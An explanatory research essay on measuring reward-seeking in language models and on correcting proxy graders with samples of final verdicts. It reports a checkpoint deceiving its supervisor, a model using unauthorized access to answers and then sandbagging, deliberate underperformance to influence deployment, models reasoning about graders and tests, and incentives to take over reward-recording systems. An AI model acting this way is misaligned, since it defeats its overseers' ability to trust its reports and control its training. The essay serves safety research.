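Højmark and colleagues could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, as in that example. But a capable model may recognize such a prompt as a test and then act on a guess about what the tester wants. When the researchers tried this method, it could detect reward-seeking but gave no consistent answer about whether it had grown during training. They therefore taught the preference through further training, in these steps:

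1. They picked a choice of coding style that makes no difference to whether a program works, such as building a list with a loop or with a one-line "comprehension".
2. They had a language model write about 4,600 documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers, set in a world where OpenAI's automatic grader rewards comprehensions. Another 4,600 described users who prefer loops.
3. They trained one copy of the model on both sets, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. No document was meant to show an AI model following either preference.
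4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning any preference, and counted how often each used comprehensions.

The result is the *grader gap*, which is separate from the gap between the proxy and the final judge:

grader gap = R(grader wants f, users want f′) − R(grader wants f′, users want f)

Here f and f′ are the two styles, and R is the share of responses in style f. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80 percent of its programs and the second in 30 percent, the grader gap is 50 points. The gap would be zero for a model that ignored both preferences and negative for one that followed the users' preference.

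The model needs to know both preferences because models infer one from the other. In early trials, the researchers taught a model only that a fictional EU law required comprehensions. They had trained this model to please OpenAI's leadership, and it reasoned that the leadership must want the company to comply with the law. Similarly, a model that knew only the grader's preference might follow it because it believed users shared that preference.

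A rate already near 100 percent has little room to rise, so the researchers mostly report the difference in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, a rise from 50 to 60 percent is 0.41 and a rise from 89 to 99 percent is 2.5.

### The grader gap during o3's training

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a reinforcement-learning run in o3's training. The run trained only capabilities, and the checkpoints had received no safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three style choices and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law, and averaged the results over 14 coding tests.

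The grader gap rose against all three rivals between the first and last checkpoints, with a probability of nearly 100 percent for each. Pairings without the grader changed much less, although users probably also gained relative to EU law (98 percent probability).

The rise was clear on short Python tasks but less certain on a set of longer programming exercises, where the probability of a rise was 60 to 81 percent. On coding tasks that contained an ethical dilemma, the gap between the grader and users was more likely to have fallen than risen.

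Later checkpoints also mentioned the taught facts more often in their written reasoning, which could have widened the gap without more reward-seeking. The gap still widened when the researchers kept only responses that recalled the facts correctly, but on ten of the tests this left at most 1.1 percent of the first checkpoint's responses. The models also wrote almost exclusively about the grader's preferences, perhaps because programming tasks are more closely associated with graders than with company leaders. The researchers suggest testing conflicts between the grader's preferences and Python's official style guide, which is just as closely tied to code, but they have not yet done so.

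### Honesty that depends on the grader

Quotation marks and loops matter little, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment using honesty as the behavior at stake. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse.

In the test, the model needed a file-editing tool to complete a programming task. To get permission to use the tool, it had to promise a supervisor that it would never use it. The model could then finish the task only by breaking its promise. The table shows how often it did so.

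| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87 percent of the time even before it had read any documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour, even though the leadership in that version wanted the task finished. In a second test, the model faced penalties unless it falsified regulatory reports, and the difference between the copies was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

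A developer who tested the late checkpoint while it expected a grader that rewards honesty would have seen a fairly honest model, even though the same checkpoint was ready to deceive its supervisor when it expected a different grader.

### Does the method measure what it should?

The researchers first tried the method on models whose loyalties they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the correct loyalty each time. On the other three tests, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, partly because gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader before training.

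A more independent check used two models from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. Redwood had trained them on programming tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the test files. In the gpt-oss-120b version, the average grader gap on comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points. In Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood's staff had separately had the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster. The documents about coding style never mentioned editing tests, so the larger gaps suggest that these models had learned something broader than how to edit test files.

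Teaching beliefs in this way has drawbacks. The further training produces a new model, and the researchers did not broadly check what else it changed. They needed many attempts to find a recipe that worked, so a small gap in another model could mean either that it does little reward-seeking or that it was taught the beliefs poorly. Future models may also notice that someone has planted the facts. The researchers scanned about 80,000 responses and found only one in which a model wrote that the facts might be a trick, but a model can have doubts without writing them down.

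### From unusual checkpoints to released models

The rise comes from a single training run, and nobody outside the laboratory uses a checkpoint without safety training. OpenAI compared the late checkpoint with the released o3 and found that later training had mixed effects. In a test of whether the model would falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent of runs and misbehaviour from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 percent. OpenAI does not know whether the model in the log test had acquired better reasons for behaving well or had stopped writing about its grader.

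A reader of *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* noticed that the released o3 also scored lower in that environment than the two unreleased checkpoints. According to a passage quoted in the same discussion, OpenAI has seen reasoning about reward increase again when it gave models more capabilities training after safety training, but has not studied this in depth.

*models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* disputes OpenAI's reading of the transcripts and doubts that they show metagaming at all. This disagreement is one reason to prefer experiments that change a model's belief and count its actions.

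Højmark and colleagues review related evidence from system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders grew over training. When Anthropic suppressed that model's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

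The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". These findings show that current models represent graders and sometimes act on that information. They don't show how often a model would side with a grader against its users, because nobody has published a grader gap for these models.

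### Would a reward-seeker care about a later verdict?

Whether a reward-seeking model has an incentive to satisfy a final judge who rules months after its response depends on which rewards it seeks. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) defines an *episode* as the set of actions that share a reward with the current action, so an episode has no fixed length. If a developer waits three months for a maintainer's verdict and then uses it as the reward, a model that seeks only the current episode's reward will still try to earn a good verdict. The same model has no incentive to satisfy the maintainer if the developer rewards it for passing tests today and uses the verdict only to plan the next product.

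The argument that training favours concern for the current episode has four premises:

1. Training reinforces an action according to the reward of its own episode.
2. Some training tasks force a choice between reward in this episode and reward in a later one.
3. On those tasks, a model that gives up current reward gets less reinforcement than one that takes it.
4. On all other tasks, reasoning about later episodes takes effort without changing the action, so training tends to remove it.

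Training a model to confess would give it the choice described in the second premise. The model first does a task and then, in a separate episode, earns a reward for reporting honestly whether it cheated. A model that cared about later rewards might hide a useful trick to keep developers from blocking it, even though it would lose reward for the false report. But such conflicts are rare if developers keep most training episodes separate, and the argument then depends mainly on its fourth premise. That premise is weak when longer reasoning has no downside for the model.

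Even before reinforcement learning, models learn from text that treats all copies of an AI system as one individual, and developers may reinforce this by training a stable character. If such a model starts to pursue reward, it may count the rewards of other episodes, including later ones, as its own. When episodes never affect each other, this wider aim loses the model no reward, so little in training would remove it. When episodes do affect each other, a model that understands its training could earn the current reward to avoid being changed, and so keep its wider aim.

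Developers may add to this effect when they discard or retrain models that visibly grab rewards. Redwood Research warns that this could leave *influence-seekers*, models that try to stay in use even if they get less reward. Such a model would adjust its behavior for a later judge who could withdraw it, but only where that judge is likely to discover what it did.

Hiding an aim throughout training requires accurate planning, which current models may not be capable of. A small change to the model's parameters might also turn either aim into the other, because the two differ only in how many episodes they cover.

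Researchers have measured very little that would decide between these arguments. Højmark and colleagues did not try to distinguish models that want reward for its own sake from models that seek it to protect another aim. The most relevant measurement comes from a quiz in which OpenAI let the model find out that a high score would block its deployment. The late checkpoint deliberately did badly in 1.7 percent of runs, and the released o3 in 10.8 percent. OpenAI believes the consequences for deployment were at least part of the reason. A model that wanted only a high quiz score would have answered correctly, but one that suspected a hidden grader might have failed on purpose to please it.

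Redwood Research proposes "honest tests" to distinguish models that care only about the current episode from models that seek influence. Developers would truthfully offer a model control over its own reward in an isolated setting. The first kind of model should accept, even if the developers then decide not to release it, while the second should decline. However, the model may not believe the offer, and training it on such tests could teach it to distrust them.

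A developer could also make later verdicts count by changing past rewards whenever an audit finds a problem. A model that expected this would have a reason not to deceive the person it is interacting with. It would also have a reason to take over the system that records rewards, because it could then make up for any low rewards it received before the takeover. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests that people with no access to the developer's systems might exploit the same weakness, influencing such models by offering them rewards.

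### When the model recognizes the final judge's sample

Developers can check a proxy by sending some responses to the final judge. If the model recognizes those cases, it may behave well only there. Let a be the share of responses the final judge would accept when the model expects that judge, and b the share otherwise. If the model expects the judge in a share r₁ of the sample and a share r₂ of ordinary use, the sample overstates the acceptance rate by

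(r₁ − r₂)(a − b)

Suppose a is 90 percent, b is 60 percent, and the model expects the judge in 80 percent of the sample but only 10 percent of ordinary use. The sample then shows 84 percent acceptance, while the true figure is 63 percent. A larger sample would give the wrong figure more precisely. The error disappears if the model expects the judge equally often in both settings, even if that is nearly always. (The formula assumes that the cases are otherwise alike.)

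Models have come to recognize tests more often during training. Over o3's capabilities training, the share of alignment test runs in which it wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although OpenAI had not trained it on alignment tasks. Some alignment training at least doubled this awareness, according to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. In samples of ordinary use, OpenAI confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01 percent of its own staff's coding conversations and 0.03 percent of ChatGPT's replies. The figures come from different models and methods, but they suggest that r₁ can be far larger than r₂.

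The sign of a − b is less certain. A model can recognize a test and still guess wrongly what the judge wants, and then the sample makes it look worse than it is. In the log test, the late checkpoint often reasoned about oversight and still misbehaved in 95.2 percent of runs. Retraining might correct the guess without changing what the model would do when unobserved. The first question in *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026), a list from the researchers who measured the grader gap, is whether reward-seeking models are harder to align.

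## Checking the proxy against a sample of final verdicts

Even when a model cannot recognize which responses go to the final judge, the developer still has to interpret the verdicts correctly. The developer can use a few hundred verdicts to estimate how often the final judge would accept the model's responses, and can make that estimate more precise by using the proxy's scores on thousands of other responses.

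### What correlation and agreement leave out

Developers often check a proxy by measuring its correlation with final verdicts on an old set of responses. Correlation does not reveal a constant bias, such as scoring every response too high. It was also measured on responses from an earlier policy, so it may no longer hold after training, as happened with ROUGE.

A proxy that usually agrees with the final judge can still rank models in the wrong order. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a proxy agrees with the judge on a share r of a model's responses, its score for that model can be too high or too low by as much as 1 − r. With 90 percent agreement, one model's score could be 10 points too high and another's 10 points too low, so the proxy could misorder two models whose true scores are almost 20 points apart.

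They also prove that, on yes-or-no questions, using an AI judge's answers as the answer key can even rank the best model last. This happens when the models all get right what the judge gets right, plus some questions it gets wrong, because each additional correct answer contradicts the judge.

A proxy can measure quality poorly and still be useful for comparing responses, at least when they differ a lot. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, reanalyzed 480 responses that each had a score from the proxy (GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model) and one from the gold judge (GPT-5). The correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.39, and the proxy gave 61 percent of the responses exactly 0.85. But when the proxy gave two responses different scores, GPT-5's scores put them in the same order in 73.6 percent of those pairs.

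Sood also compared policies on the same prompts, in 49 pairs of responses. The small model scored 23 pairs as ties and picked the better response in 22 of the other 26. But 18 of those 22 came from comparisons with a deliberately bad policy. The model was right in 4 cases out of 8 against the two ordinary alternatives. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that the model may be unreliable for comparing neighbouring checkpoints of one training run, since such policies are usually similar.

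### Correcting the average

The basic correction adds the average error on a small sample to the proxy's average on a large one:

estimate of E[Y] = (mean of S on N responses) + (mean of Y − S on n responses that both judges scored)

The added term estimates the gap with its sign reversed. The correction works for any proxy, however bad, as long as the n responses are a random sample of the current policy's outputs.

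Suppose a coding agent writes 10,000 changes and 80 percent pass the tests. The developer picks 200 changes at random and sends them to maintainers, who reject 26 that passed the tests and accept 2 that failed. Let Y be 1 if the maintainers accept a change and 0 if they reject it, and let S be 1 if the change passes the tests and 0 if it fails. The mean of Y − S is (2 − 26)/200 = −0.12, and its standard deviation is about 0.35. The corrected acceptance rate is 80 − 12 = 68 percent.

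The standard error combines the uncertainty from both samples:

√(0.80 × 0.20/10,000 + 0.35²/200) ≈ 0.025

A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the rate is 68 percent, plus or minus about 5 points. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 200 verdicts, so running the tests on another 100,000 changes would hardly narrow the interval.

Without the test results, the 200 verdicts would give a margin of 6.5 points. The maintainers' verdicts have a variance of 0.68 × 0.32 ≈ 0.218, compared with 0.35² ≈ 0.123 for the differences Y − S. Combined with the test results, the 200 verdicts therefore give the same precision as about 200 × 0.218/0.123 ≈ 355 verdicts used alone, if we ignore the small uncertainty in the tests' average.

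Noticing a change in the gap takes more verdicts than measuring it roughly. Suppose the developer wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a further shift of 5 points, using the usual 5 percent threshold for false alarms. The number of new verdicts needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.35² / 0.05² ≈ 384

This assumes that the developer knows the old gap exactly. If the developer estimated it from only 200 verdicts, no number of new verdicts is enough, because that estimate alone has a standard error of 2.5 points and the test requires a total standard error of at most 1.8. With samples of equal size before and after, the developer needs about 770 verdicts in each.

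Maintainers disagree with each other, which adds to the standard deviation. Even so, one verdict on each of 400 changes gives a better estimate of the average than two verdicts on each of 200.

### Prediction-powered inference

Statisticians call the basic correction *prediction-powered inference* (PPI). Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for scientists who have a few measurements and many machine predictions, for instance of protein structures. It also works for quantiles and regression coefficients, and its confidence intervals are valid without any assumptions about the system that makes the predictions.

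A valid interval can still be a wide one. If the proxy flips a coin, Y − S varies more than Y does, and the developer would do better to ignore the proxy. *PPI++* (2023) solves this problem with an adjustable weight λ:

estimate = (mean of Y on the sample) + λ × (mean of S on all responses − mean of S on the sample)

If the sample happens to contain too many changes that pass the tests, the second term lowers the estimate. A weight of 0 ignores the proxy and a weight of 1 gives the basic correction. The best weight is Cov(Y, S)/Var(S), divided by 1 + n/N, which is about 0.77 in the example.

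### Correction by error rates

An older method comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen used it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It uses the proxy's false-positive rate ρ⁺ and false-negative rate ρ⁻. If the proxy accepts a share p of all responses, the share that the final judge would accept is

θ = (p − ρ⁺) / J

where J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ is Youden's index. In the example, the maintainers rejected 64 changes, of which 26 had passed the tests, so ρ⁺ is 40.6 percent. They accepted 136, of which 2 had failed, so ρ⁻ is 1.5 percent. J is 0.579 and θ is (0.80 − 0.406)/0.579 ≈ 0.68, the same as before. The methods differ in how precise they are:

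| Method, with the same 200 verdicts | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts alone | 68% | ±6.5 points |
| Correction by error rates | 68% | ±7.2 points |
| Basic correction (PPI) | 68% | ±4.9 points |
| PPI with the best weight (PPI++) | 68% | ±4.8 points |

Correcting by error rates is worse here than discarding the test results, because dividing by J magnifies every error in the estimated rates. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, unless the proxy is perfect, PPI is more precise than this method in large samples when both use the same verdicts.

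They also tested the methods with people as final judges. Visitors to Chatbot Arena had voted on 414 to 494 contests between Claude Opus 4 and each of three other models. The researchers used a random tenth of these votes to correct the verdicts of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, and repeated this over 1,000 random splits. In some cases, the 90 percent intervals based on the raw AI verdicts missed the true win rate in every split. PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should and were 0.27 to 0.30 wide. Intervals based on error rates were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, most of the possible range.

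But by the standard formula, 41 to 49 votes alone would give an interval only about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so the AI judges seem to have saved no votes in this experiment. Their J was between 0.14 and 0.46, so they predicted visitors' preferences poorly.

### When the proxy's score rises

The error-rate method's one real advantage is that a developer may be able to reuse the rates on a new policy. Suppose the coding agent trains for another month and the share of changes that pass the tests rises from 80 to 90 percent, but the developer has no new verdicts.

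If the agent has really improved and the tests make the same kinds of errors as before, the error-rate formula gives the right answer, (0.90 − 0.406)/0.579 ≈ 85 percent. Subtracting the old 12-point gap gives 78 percent, which is too low. But if the agent has only learned to get more bad changes past the tests, and maintainers would still accept 68 percent, then 78 percent is 10 points too high and 85 percent is 17 points too high. In this second case, if the false-positive rate has risen by δ, the formula with the old error rates overestimates acceptance by (1 − θ)δ/J, while subtracting the old gap overestimates it by only (1 − θ)δ.

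The old verdicts cannot distinguish these two cases, but fifty new ones usually could. The mean of Y − S would be about −0.05 in the first case and about −0.22 in the second.

In experiments, Landesberg and Narayan varied the mix of verdicts used for calibration while keeping the judge's error rates fixed. Response A won 51 percent of the real contests. Their own method underestimated that rate by 14 points when A won 30 percent of the calibration contests, and overestimated it by 14 points when A won 70 percent. Correcting for the judge's error rates was off by less than one point on average. But when the calibration and real mixes matched, their method's intervals were nine times narrower than those from this correction.

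Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that reusing error rates across models can reverse their ranking. He compared two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with an answer key. Gemma scored 4.8 points higher. But he estimated that Qwen was better by 33 points, with an interval from 19 to 49, when he used Mistral Large as the AI judge and one set of error rates for both models. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, because it accepted so many of Gemma's wrong answers. PPI++, using verdicts on each model's own answers, correctly favored Gemma but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

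Fiedler recommends comparing J between models before sharing error rates. This requires final verdicts on every model, which reduces the saving from sharing. The results can still be wrong when models pass this check. On mathematics questions, Gemma's and Qwen's values of J were statistically compatible, yet sharing error rates turned Gemma's true lead of 0.3 points into a clear lead of 8.9 points for Qwen.

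A developer with fresh verdicts on the current policy should therefore use PPI++. Using error rates makes sense when the developer has no fresh verdicts but has good reason to think that only the share of good responses has changed, though training against the proxy is a reason to doubt this. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a version of the error-rate method that lets the rates differ between kinds of output, which would help if the developer knew which kinds mattered.

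### How many verdicts a proxy can save

There is a limit to what any such method can achieve. Dorner and colleagues prove that n final verdicts, combined with any number of yes-or-no proxy scores, can do the work of at most

n / (1 − ρ²)

verdicts used alone, where ρ is the correlation between Y and S on the policy's responses. The limit holds for every unbiased method that samples responses at random. In the coding example ρ² is 0.456, so even with unlimited test results the 200 verdicts could not replace more than about 368.

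Their main result concerns new models that may be better than the judge. If the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right, then ρ² is at most one half. Using the judge can then reduce the number of verdicts needed by at most half, however much extra AI scoring is done.

A judge that accepts every response agrees with the final judge as often as the responses are right. The theorem therefore applies to judges that agree with the final judge no more often than this one does. If the model is right 90 percent of the time, the theorem covers even a judge with 90 percent agreement. Suppose such a judge rejects every wrong answer, but also rejects correct answers that make up 10 percent of all responses. Then ρ² is 0.44 and each verdict counts as 1.8 verdicts.

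The limit of two does not apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as with a proof that a program can verify. It also does not apply when the evaluated model is weak or when the developer has enough data to train a specialized judge. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four.

In practice, savings rarely exceeded a factor of two. Dorner and colleagues tested several judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and found larger savings only when strong models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker one. On MT-Bench, where experts compared chatbot responses, the savings from using GPT-4 as a judge stayed below a factor of two for all six models. These models are now old, but the theorem does not depend on their age.

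The coding agent does not meet the theorem's condition, because the tests agree with maintainers on 86 percent of changes and maintainers accept 68 percent. The saving is still less than a factor of two, and it would shrink as the agent improved. If maintainers accepted 95 percent of its changes and the tests' error rates stayed the same, each maintainer verdict would count as at most 1.6 verdicts.

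### Causal Judge Evaluation

The methods so far need new verdicts for every policy. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (CJE), which Landesberg and Narayan published in December 2025 and revised in January 2026, tries to learn the relation between proxy and final verdict once and then check whether it still holds. It works like this:

1. A cheap judge scores all of the starting policy's responses, and the final judge scores a small random sample of them.
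2. The developer fits a surrogate index f, here a curve that predicts the final score from the proxy score. The curve may never fall as the proxy score rises, and its average over the sample must equal the average final score. A more flexible version also uses the response's length, so that a long response can get a lower prediction than a short one with the same proxy score.
3. A new policy answers the prompts, the cheap judge scores its responses, and the developer averages the predictions.
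4. The final judge scores perhaps 50 to 200 of the new policy's responses. The developer tests whether the average of Y − f(S, X) is zero, where X stands for features such as length.

If the test fails, the developer has to fit a new curve or refrain from reporting a score for that policy.

Landesberg and Narayan tried the method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The starting policy was Llama 3.3 70B. The other four policies were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a changed system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a policy instructed to be unhelpful and confusing. GPT-4.1 nano was the cheap judge.

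The final judge in this experiment was GPT-5, not a person, so every figure shows how well one AI model can stand in for another that costs about sixteen times as much.

A 95 percent confidence interval should contain the true average in about 95 of 100 repetitions. Intervals based on the cheap judge's raw scores contained GPT-5's average in none of 50 runs. After calibration, the intervals contained it about 95 percent of the time, but only when the researchers allowed for uncertainty in the calibration curve by refitting it on thousands of random resamples of the data. When they treated the curve as exact, the intervals contained GPT-5's average only 15 to 52 percent of the time. All these figures exclude the unhelpful policy.

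Calibration improved rankings less. The raw scores put 90.9 percent of pairs of policies in the right order. The calibrated scores did so for 91.8 percent, or 94.4 percent when the calibration curve also used response length.

The test in step 4 passed the three ordinary policies and flagged the unhelpful one. GPT-5's scores for the unhelpful policy were on average 0.31 lower than the curve predicted, on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy still ranked last, so the error didn't affect the ranking, but its estimated score was far too high.

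A shift of 0.31 is easy to detect. Sood's figures imply that individual final scores differ from such predictions by roughly 0.21. The test would then have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of about 0.08 with 50 verdicts, or about 0.04 with 200. A policy that passes may still be off by a few hundredths, and two versions of a model often differ by no more than that. Landesberg and Narayan also detected an average difference of −0.065 in another experiment, where GPT-4o-mini judged programs it had written and unit tests gave the final verdicts.

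The unhelpful policy was also instructed to be unhelpful, rather than trained against GPT-4.1 nano, so the experiment does not show how the relation between the two judges changes during training. A policy that learns to fool GPT-4.1 nano may also fool GPT-5, and then Y − f(S, X) would stay near zero while people became less satisfied. The same test could detect this if step 4 used human verdicts.

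An average error of zero can hide errors that cancel out. If the curve is too low for ordinary responses and too high for the highest-scoring ones, the test can still pass, even though training moves the policy towards those high scores. Landesberg and Narayan suggest repeating the test within each tenth of the score range, which takes more verdicts. They also warn that the curve has no data beyond the scores in its sample, so it stays flat when a new policy scores higher than anything the final judge has seen.

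### Verdicts that come late

If final verdicts take three months to arrive, they apply to outputs from the policy as it was three months ago. If the gap between the proxy's acceptance rate and the judge's has grown by half a percentage point a week since then, the acceptance rate corrected using those verdicts is about 6 points too high.

In principle, the developer could instead adjust the old verdicts by giving more weight to responses that the new policy is more likely to write than the old one was. Landesberg and Narayan expected this to work, but it ordered pairs of policies correctly only 38 to 47 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Old and new policies rarely write the same long text, so a few responses get almost all the weight. Even when the new policy was the same model with a different random seed, the weighted sample's effective size was only 26 percent of its nominal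 size, partly because the probabilities from the model's provider were unreliable.

Old verdicts are also worse training data for an AI judge. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained AI judges to pick the correct one of two answers to mathematics problems, using answers from older, weaker models such as Gemma 2 9B. On answers from newer, stronger models, the judges' accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points across nine combinations of judge and training method. Some of this drop could be because stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot. But judges trained on the newer answers did 0.3 to 7.6 points better on the same test, so the age of the data matters too. The final verdicts in this study came from an answer key, so new ones took no extra effort to get, unlike verdicts from maintainers.

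For slow verdicts, a developer can split the correction in two. Let Y₀ be the maintainer's opinion on the day of the change and Y the opinion after three months of use. Then

estimate of E[Y] = (mean of S now) + (mean of Y₀ − S on new changes) + (mean of Y − Y₀ on old changes)

If 80 percent of new changes pass the tests, maintainers' immediate approval rate is 8 points lower, and they later reversed their approval of 4 percent of last quarter's changes, the estimated final approval rate is 68 percent. Only the 4 percent figure is out of date, but that is still a risk because training can change how often people later reverse their verdicts, as it did in the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues.

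### Verdicts that never come

All of these formulas assume a random sample, but maintainers do not answer at random. They may approve small, tidy changes within the hour and leave confusing ones for months. Suppose 150 of 200 verdicts arrive and 72 percent of them are acceptances. The true rate in the sample could be anywhere from 54 percent, if the maintainers would have rejected all the missing changes, to 79 percent, if they would have accepted them all. That range is much wider than the sampling error. Obtaining 40 of the 50 missing verdicts would narrow it to 5 points, and would help more than sending out another 200 changes with the same reply rate.

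Landesberg and Narayan use a weaker assumption than complete randomness. Among responses with the same proxy score and features, those with a final verdict must be no better or worse than those without. A developer can ensure this by choosing at random which responses to send to the judge and insisting on a verdict for each, but not by relying on whatever users happen to report.

Uneven sampling does no harm if the developer plans it and corrects for it. Suppose 10 percent of the agent's changes edit a test file, which looks suspicious, and the developer sends maintainers 100 of these and 100 others. If the mean of Y − S is −0.50 in the suspicious group and −0.08 in the rest, the overall correction is 0.1 × (−0.50) + 0.9 × (−0.08) ≈ −0.12. Averaging the 200 differences without weighting them would give −0.29, and a corrected rate of 51 percent instead of 68 percent.

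### Samples that developers use twice

Suppose a developer has ten equally good versions of the coding agent, collects 200 verdicts on each and keeps the one with the best corrected rate. Each rate has a standard error of 2.5 points. If the errors are independent, the chosen version will look 3.9 points better than it is, on average. This is the winner's curse again, now in the final verdicts. The developer can remove the bias by estimating the chosen version's rate from new verdicts.

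The same thing happens more slowly when a developer reruns one set of 200 tasks after every repair, because the repairs come to fit those tasks.

Testing a calibration curve on the same verdicts used to fit it is also a form of reuse, because the curve will partly follow the noise in them. Setting half of the verdicts aside for the test avoids this but wastes data. A common remedy is to split the verdicts into, say, five parts, fit the curve on four, measure its errors on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) develops a method for using one small set of labels both to train a predictor and to correct it. This method is consistently more precise than setting some of the labels aside for training.

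### A schedule for the coding agent

The figures below show how many verdicts a developer would need for a whole training run. They assume that Y − S keeps a standard deviation of 0.35 and that the developer wants an 80 percent chance of noticing a shift in the gap.

| When | Final verdicts | What they can show |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 800 | The starting gap, to within 2.4 points |
| At each of five checkpoints | 100 | A shift of about 13 points since the start |
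| Before release | 800 | A shift of about 5 points since the start |
| Three months after release | 400 of the release sample, judged again | How many verdicts have changed, to within about 3 points |

The checkpoints use a stricter false-alarm threshold of 1 percent, because five tests at 5 percent each would raise a false alarm in up to a quarter of healthy runs. With only 100 verdicts, a checkpoint can catch a sudden collapse but not a slow drift. Pooling three neighbouring checkpoints lowers the smallest detectable shift to about 8 points, but the developer learns less about when the shift began. The last row assumes that about a tenth of the verdicts change.

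The schedule requires 2,500 verdicts in total. At ten minutes each, they would take maintainers about 417 hours, compared with 204,800 hours for judging every response in the example training run at the beginning. A developer who can get only a quarter as many verdicts can still run the schedule, but the smallest shift each check can detect doubles.

At each stage, the developer should draw the changes at random from the agent's ordinary work and mix them with human-written ones, so that neither the agent nor the maintainers can tell which changes are part of the check. The developer must not use the release sample to choose between versions. If its result leads the developer to pick another version, that version needs its own sample of 800 verdicts.

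## Detecting and correcting the gap during training

The coding agent's schedule includes final verdicts at only five checkpoints, and a slow judge may deliver them after the run has ended. In the meantime, a developer can look for signs of exploitation in the responses and change the reward to leave less to exploit. Once the verdicts arrive, the developer can also use them to help repair the proxy.

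### Judges with a planted bias

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows when the policy began to exploit its judge, so it is hard to tell whether a detector works. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this in June by planting the bias themselves. Their reward is

S = S₀ + 0.5b

where S₀ is the score an AI rater gives after applying a rubric, and b is 1 if a second AI rater finds a certain feature in the response and 0 if it doesn't. The average of S − S₀ is therefore half the share of responses that contain the feature, and the researchers could follow it at every step.

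Researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following tasks and on medical questions, planting one of four biases in each run. They counted an exploit as starting at the step when both the average bonus and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature passed set thresholds.

| Feature that earns the bonus | Instruction following | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
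| Phrases of blessing | Never | Step 68 |
| A set format | Step 301 | Never |
| Praise for the response itself | Step 478 | Step 460 |

The policy never exploited two of the eight biases. Wang and colleagues suspect that it hardly ever produced the relevant features on those tasks, so it might have exploited these biases too in a longer run.

The policy began to exploit a feature sooner when the feature was more common in good responses relative to bad ones. The researchers measured this over the first 60 steps by dividing the odds that a good response contained the feature by the odds that a bad one did. In medicine, the ratio was 1.02 for blessings, 0.91 for the favoured words and 0.57 for self-praise, and the policy began to exploit them in that order. The order also matched for instruction following, though the pattern rests on six runs in total.

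A late start did not make an exploit less harmful. The policy trained with the self-praise bias scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. With the other two exploits in medicine, the final scores were 43.2 and 44.4. A developer who tested the judge in a 400-step training run would have missed its worst flaw.

In these experiments, the final judge was another AI model. S₀ lacks the planted bias, but it may have other biases that the policy learned to exploit without anyone noticing.

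### An agent that reads the training log

Wang and colleagues then built an auditing agent and gave it the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores from each run, but not S₀ or b. The agent compares early responses with late ones, guesses what the policy may be exploiting, and counts how often that feature occurs. It then narrows down the step at which the feature started to become much more frequent and reads high-scoring responses from around that time. If the evidence supports none of its guesses, it raises no alarm.

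The better of two versions found the exploit in all six affected runs and misdated its start by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the format bias, which spread so slowly that its starting point is debatable. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, also found all six exploits but dated them less accurately. One version placed the start of self-praise in medicine at step 158 instead of 460. Two simpler monitors, which looked at each step separately, missed three of the six runs, and showing one of them the scores did not help.

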